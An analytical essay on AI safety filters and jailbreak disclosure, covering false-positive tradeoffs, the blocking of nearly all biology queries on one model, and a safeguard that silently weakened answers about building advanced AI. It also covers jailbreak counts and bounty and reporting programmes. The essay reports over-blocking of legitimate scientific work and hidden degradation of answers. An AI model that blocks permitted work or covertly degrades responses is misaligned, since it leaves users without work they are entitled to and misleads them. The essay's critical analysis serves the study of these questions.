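With these invented numbers, the wider margin stops four more harmful requests and blocks 45,000 more harmless ones, or about 11,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. That could be justified if the four requests would have helped someone to build a biological weapon, but clearly not if they would only have produced mild insults. A company therefore needs a different margin for each kind of harm, and should spend money on better filters before it widens any margin.

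A single block is also poor evidence against a user, because even with the better filter in the example, five out of six blocked requests are innocent. Repeated blocks are stronger evidence, but a virologist doing ordinary work would also trigger a biology filter repeatedly.

### Who gets blocked by mistake

An average refusal rate doesn't show whether a small group of users gets most of the refusals. Tech Jacks Solutions reports Anthropic's early figure that Fable 5's classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and points out that this means little to someone whose work triggers them. If 4% of sessions were about biology and the classifiers interrupted all of those and no others, the average rate would be 4%, but a biologist who used the model only for biology would be interrupted in every session.

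Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model. The company defends this as a tradeoff that let it release Fable 5 to everyone else weeks or months earlier. In August, it retrained the classifier that blocks these queries on a more detailed constitution, which reduced the blocks by about 85% in its own tests.

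Most of the benefit went to doctors and to people with everyday questions, such as patients trying to understand their lab results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. Its verification programme offers life scientists more permissive safeguards on some of its models. That should help people at established laboratories, but probably does less for students and amateurs with no employer to vouch for them.

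Filters also wrongly flag requests from other scientists. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' false alarms were more noticeable on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their separate classifiers did. OpenAI warns that Astra's checks can stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no direct connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI also claims that Astra itself handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. If so, better training can reduce both kinds of error, but this is the developer's own result and covers only the model, not the filters around it.

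Users can at least work around a refusal they know about. At launch, Fable 5 also gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that a paragraph in a 319-page document disclosed this, and that AI researchers were furious when they noticed. Anthropic soon made the switch to a weaker model visible. Its statement, which Willison reproduces, explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Anthropic conceded that hiding the safeguard had been the wrong trade-off. I think that's right, because someone who doesn't know that a filter has weakened an answer may rely on it, and can't report the mistake.

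### Why the protection stays with one company

These safeguards protect only one company's service. If Claude refuses a request, the user can try another chatbot, which may be easier to jailbreak. FAR.AI's test found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for Claude Fable 5. People who download a model's weights can use it without vetting, filters or account review unless they set these up themselves.

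Some filters are hard to share, even when everyone wants to share them. A probe works on the activations of the model it was built for, so another model needs its own. A company that rents access to a model can't read its activations, so it can't run a probe. Text filters are easier to share, and OpenAI has published one, gpt-oss-safeguard, for others to run. A published filter helps an honest deployer of an open model, but someone who downloaded the model to misuse it won't install the filter.

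A filter for one subject doesn't protect against harmful content on another. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud that involves no malicious software, and a filter for chemical weapons doesn't stop someone from using a model to make a sexual picture of a female colleague.

Filters on the best model therefore mainly guard against misuse of abilities that no other available model has. They are worth having because these abilities may be the most dangerous, and because some people will give up after a refusal. But the filters become less useful as less protected models gain the same abilities.

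### Reporting and fixing jailbreaks

Developers can improve filters when people report what gets past them. OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, mitigates it and tests again, and checks new models against the jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Some companies pay for reports through bounty programmes. Anthropic paid testers $95,000 during the trial of its prototype classifiers and $55,000 after a public challenge.

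In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued that the system for reporting jailbreaks was failing. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic accept weapons-related reports only from researchers who have won a place on their programmes and signed a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company may not be free to warn others whose models it also works on. The companies also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish.

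Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the reason for confidentiality, which is that publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed helps attackers. They object to secrecy without an end date. In traditional software security, researchers usually kept a flaw secret for a few months while the company repaired it. They could privately warn other affected companies during that time, and then they published. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so he has a stake in the terms of disclosure, but the comparison with software is fair.

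Google replies that a disclosure programme is unsuitable for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they gave users nowhere to describe a method and no promise of a response. They also dispute that fixes are slow, since some techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

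Anthropic trained a classifier against Amazon's technique in under three weeks, so a company can act quickly on a specific report. But a patch for one technique doesn't fix the underlying weakness. Even if Google is right about that weakness, it would still need the reports to know what to work on.

Some terms for reporting jailbreaks have improved. After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme through which anyone can report cyber jailbreaks without signing a confidentiality agreement. The programme doesn't pay, but researchers may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic also announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and OpenAI has a similar rapid-response programme. The new severity scales could make the grading of jailbreaks less arbitrary. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want Anthropic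 to offer equally open terms for weapons-related jailbreaks, where secrecy is easier to justify but an unreported flaw could do more damage.

The independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose has a precedent in CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute that has handled reports about ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC, but the tool cannot make a developer respond.
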